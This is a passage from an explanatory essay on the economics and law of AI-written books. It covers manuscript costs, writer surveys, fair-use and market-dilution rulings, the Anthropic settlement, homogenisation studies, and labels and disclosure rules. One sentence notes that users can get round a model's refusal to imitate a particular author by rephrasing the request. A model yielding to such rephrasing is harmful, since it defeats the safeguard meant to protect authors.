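Chakrabarty and colleagues also point out that their $81 covers only raw text. Someone still has to plan the book, guide the model through it piece by piece, edit the result, and pay for a cover and marketing. If an editor spent 100 hours at $40 an hour making the text publishable, the manuscript would cost $4,081, and the saving would fall from 99.7% to 84%.

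Even so, low costs change which books are worth publishing. If a self-published author earns $2 a copy, a $25,000 manuscript breaks even after 12,500 sales, the edited AI manuscript after about 2,040 and the raw AI manuscript after 41. Somebody who doesn't care about quality can profit from a book that almost nobody buys, and can publish another the next day. This is an inference from costs, but Coral Hart's 370 romances in under two years are consistent with it.

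Such books are hard to count because few carry a label and detectors miss the best-disguised ones. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day. That still allows more than 1,000 a year, about five times Hart's pace, so it stops only the most extreme cases. Amazon also asks self-publishers to declare AI-generated text, but does not show customers their answers.

Cheap AI books can reduce human authors' income even if those authors keep all their readers. Amazon's subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, pays authors from a monthly fund according to how many pages subscribers read. If AI books came to make up a tenth of all pages read, while subscribers read as many human-written pages as before and the fund stayed the same size, human authors would earn a tenth less. Amazon sets the size of the fund and could enlarge it, so this example shows a possible loss,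 not a measured one.

### How many writers use AI

Many writers who face this competition also use AI, though estimates of how many vary widely. The essayist Stanislav Lvovsky cites a November 2025 survey by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the author Josh Bernoff, in which 61% of writers used AI tools in some part of their work, and a poll by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 13% did.

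Lvovsky attributes the gap to the Guild polling more traditionally literary writers, while the broad survey covered the whole profession, including people who write for businesses. That can explain only part of the gap. In the broad survey, 42% of fiction authors used AI, so a poll of fiction authors alone should have found about 42%, not 13%.

The rest probably comes from who replied and what counted as use. People who like AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and "some part of their process" covers both looking up a date and generating a chapter. In Clementine Collett's survey of British novelists, about a third used AI, mostly for tasks such as finding information. None of these figures measures how much published prose comes from a model.

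### If general readers prefer AI text

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria considered which authors would lose sales to AI books. He expected famous authors to lose few, because their readers look for them by name, but thought lesser-known authors were more at risk. AI might do little harm to Agatha Christie, he wrote, but could stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing. He also thought that practical writing, such as news reports and gardening guides, was more exposed than novels, whose readers care about style, character and perhaps who the author is.

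Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a distinctive style offers famous authors little protection, because readers in their study preferred imitations written by fine-tuned models. Copyright does not cover style, so a competitor can legally sell a book that sounds like Roxane Gay's as long as it doesn't copy her sentences.

Their experiment supports the judge's view at least as much as their own. The AI beat talented but mostly unknown writers, not the famous authors themselves. A reader who wants the new Roxane Gay book will not accept an imitation just because it wins a blind test. The imitation is more likely to appeal to a reader who has finished all of Gay's books and wants something similar, and who might otherwise have tried a new human author.

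Lvovsky expects the damage to fall on steady, formulaic work, including much romance, thriller and detective fiction, which many writers depend on for income. In the StoryScope study, a program distinguished AI stories from human ones by their structure with 93% accuracy, but it did worst on mystery and detective fiction. This suggests AI comes closest to human writing where the conventions are strictest. Readers still might not switch, since fans of detective series are often loyal to one detective.

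Direct evidence of lost sales is scarce. In the Kadrey case, an expert for Meta testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible short-term effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books. But other chatbots had been available for more than a year by then, and people can generate books without Llama, so comparing sales before and after its release would miss most of the harm that AI in general might have done.

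In Collett's survey, 39% of novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. They may be right, but an author can seldom tell whether low royalties are due to AI, a weak cover or a bad year for bookshops. The Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk said in May 2026 that her next long novel would probably be her last, because spending years on one no longer makes economic sense. In Lvovsky's account, she did not blame AI for this.

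### Market dilution in court

American copyright law permits some copying without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Courts weigh four factors, the most important being the effect on the market for the copied work. Under the theory of market dilution, training a model on books can harm their market even if the model never reproduces a sentence, because people can use it to sell large numbers of competing books. The US Copyright Office endorsed this theory in a 2025 report, while calling it "uncharted territory". The Office said, for example, that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones the AI was trained on.

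Critics object that copyright has never protected authors from competition. A thousand people can read Barbara Cartland and write romances without infringing her copyright. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* criticises the Copyright Office for adopting a new, untested theory that counts competition from non-infringing books as harm. In Bartz v. Anthropic, another authors' lawsuit, Judge William Alsup similarly compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well.

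Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution", and that no schoolchild can produce millions of books. Chakrabarty and colleagues add that people read books, whereas a developer has to copy them to train a model. The disagreement is about whether copyright protects authors only from copies that replace their books, or also from competition that unauthorised copying made possible.

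Chhabria accepted the dilution theory but ruled for Meta in June 2025. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and presented no data on it. He listed the questions they would have had to answer, and evidence has since accumulated on some of them.

| Question | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can the model produce competing books, now or soon? | Hart drafts whole romances with current chatbots, but a plaintiff must show this for the defendant's own model |
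| Do those books compete in the plaintiff's market? | Plausible for romance, doubtful for a comedian's memoir |
| How many sales do they take? | Blind tests show what readers prefer in short texts, but not what they stop buying |
| Would the threat be smaller if developers could not copy protected books? | Fine-tuning on authors' books improved the imitations greatly, but Pageshift trained its book-writing model on out-of-copyright novels |

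The last question may be the hardest for authors. If a model trained only on old books could write a saleable thriller, copying new ones would not have caused the damage. Pageshift's experiment does not settle this, because the general model it started from may have been trained on copyrighted books.

Alsup rejected the dilution argument, as the law firm Troutman (2025) notes, and found that training on books was lawful. But he ruled that Anthropic had wrongfully collected millions of books from pirate websites. *Training on Trial* (2026) contrasts this ruling with Chhabria's analysis, in which the pirated source was not decisive. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The court gave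 final approval on 20 July 2026, and the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November. The settlement compensates for piracy, so it is not evidence that AI books have reduced anyone's sales.

The Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), decided in September, was the first ruling on AI training by a US appeals court. Ross had used thousands of summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a search engine for court opinions. The judges held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose. A company that trains a model on thrillers to sell thrillers seems to be in a similar position. But Ross's program only found existing passages, while a chatbot writes new ones. Claims Journal's *Appeals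 Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that this difference separates the case from the dozens of suits over generative AI.

So the central question remained open. In July, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) reported that there was no immediate appeal of the fair-use ruling in the Kadrey case, that a trial was scheduled on other issues, and that The New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending. In March 2026, about ten thousand authors put their names to *Don't Steal This Book* to protest a proposed British exception that would let AI companies train on books without permission or payment.

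Authors who won on dilution would not necessarily stop AI writing. Chhabria noted that a developer who loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence. At $3,000 a book, as in the Anthropic settlement, licences to imitate an author with ten books would cost $30,000, more than the price of a manuscript by one of the MFA writers. Licences for half a million books would cost a leading AI company about $1.5 billion, the amount Anthropic has already agreed to pay. Licences at that price would deter small imitators much more than large laboratories.

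### Who owns a machine's novel

The two identical ferry novels would have very different legal positions. In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a case about a picture that a computer scientist said his system had made by itself, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The Copyright Office says that prompts alone do not make someone an author, but that people can claim copyright in the parts they wrote and in their creative arrangement or revision of AI material.

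Anyone could therefore reprint the model's ferry novel, while the ferry operator could sue a publisher who copied hers. Sorrentino, who revised GPT-4's scenes line by line, would have a good claim to much of his text. The rule may matter little for a typical AI romance, because few people bother to pirate a book that sells a few dozen copies. It matters much more to a publisher that pays €300,000 for a novel and needs exclusive rights to earn the money back. The rule would probably discourage purely machine-written books at the expensive end of the market and have little effect at the cheap end.

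It also gives people who use AI heavily a financial reason to hide that use, since they could lose their rights to a book if they are honest about how they made it.

### If trained readers prefer AI text

Fine-tuned models now roughly match MFA writers on short imitations. The jobs closest to that task are ghostwriting, tie-in novels and series that hired writers produce under a famous name, which all pay writers to write in someone else's voice. AI would probably replace these writers first, although there seem to be no published figures on whether it has begun to.

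Famous authors might gain. A bestselling novelist who holds the rights to her books could have a model trained on them for about the price of a good dinner, and publish more often without hiring anyone. The writer she would otherwise have hired would lose the fee and the years of paid practice that some novelists need before they write anything of their own.

Chakrabarty and colleagues think that training a model on one author's complete works and using it to imitate that author should not be fair use, while a general model has a better claim to fair use because it serves many purposes. They suggest that developers of general models could block imitations of particular authors, but concede that users can get round a refusal by rephrasing the request.

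### If AI writes great books, and what happens to literature as a whole

No AI novel has ranked with the best human ones, so the consequences of reaching the highest threshold are conjecture. Better AI books would strengthen both sides' arguments on fair use. Readers would plainly gain, which would help AI companies because courts count public benefits when they weigh market harm, but the stronger competition would help authors argue that they had been harmed. Chhabria thought authors such as Agatha Christie were fairly safe, but they would be less so if equally good AI books sold for a dollar.

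Great books are also great partly because they are unlike the others, and there is evidence that AI can make stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories whose writers could see up to five AI ideas about 8% higher for novelty than those written without help, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

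These were very short stories by mostly non-professional writers, and GPT-4 is an old model. The result still agrees with StoryScope and with the Japanese experiment, in which editing AI drafts seemed to even out quality more than raise it. According to Lvovsky, StoryScope compared six versions of each story, one by a person and five by different models, and the human version was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

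Models' writing also changes less over time than people's. Lvovsky describes a study of 412 authors whose themes and emotional tone shifted between 2012 and 2024, while models showed no similar shift even when they could see their own earlier writing. He thinks this follows from how models work, because nothing happens to a fixed model between requests. Developers release new models every few months, but those change every user's prose at once.

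Some of the sameness in AI writing is avoidable. Lvovsky cites a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers with an estimated probability for each, then picks an unlikely one. The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with no measured loss of quality, but most users will presumably take the first answer.

Adding similar books makes unusual ones harder to find but does not remove them. If 100 of 10,000 new novels are unusual and AI adds 30,000 conventional ones, the unusual novels fall from 1% of the total to 0.25%, and a reader browsing at random has to look through four times as many books to find one. The greater danger is that too few readers find these novels and their authors stop writing as a result.

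### Certificates, disclosure rules and contracts

Writers' organisations have responded by trying to make human work easier to identify. The Authors Guild's website, which carries its *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), also offers a "Human Authored" certification mark that authors can put on their books if they declare that a person wrote the text. Small uses of AI, such as spell-checking, don't disqualify a book.

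Like the Caine Prize's declarations, the mark depends on authors telling the truth, and no published study seems to have measured whether it increases sales. The label experiments suggest it might, since book buyers said they would pay more for a human author's book, but readers who had already started a story offered hardly any more real money. If the mark became common, readers might start to suspect books without it, including those by human authors who had never applied.

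Compulsory disclosure would, in principle, also apply to dishonest authors. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. The requirement therefore largely excludes novels.

Labels can also change how people work. In the experiments behind *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, participants made pictures with an AI tool, and some expected the audience to see a label disclosing this. Most of those who expected a label left the creative work to the tool. The researchers attribute this to fear that audiences would not recognise their contribution.

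That fear seems justified for writing, since readers penalised a story described as a collaboration with AI about as much as one described as written by AI alone. An author who must disclose any use of AI would therefore gain little or nothing with readers by doing most of the work. The effect on novelists could be weaker, because they may care more about their books than volunteers care about a picture. A label that distinguished checking grammar from generating chapters might avoid the problem.

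Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts could make prominent disclosure a condition of fair use, so that informed readers would choose human books. They admit that lower prices could undo this effect. If buyers really value a labelled AI book at five to six dollars less than a human one, the AI publisher can offset the difference by charging six dollars less, which is easy when the manuscript costs so little.

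The Authors Guild publishes model contract clauses on AI that authors can ask for, including one that stops a publisher from licensing a book for AI training without the author's consent. Publishers can make authors promise that they wrote the text, though such a promise is no easier to check than the certification mark. There is no good evidence yet on how often publishers accept the authors' clauses or whether either side keeps to them. The clauses also bind only the people who sign them, so unless a court rules against it, a stranger can still buy a novelist's ebooks and train a model on them, as the researchers did.
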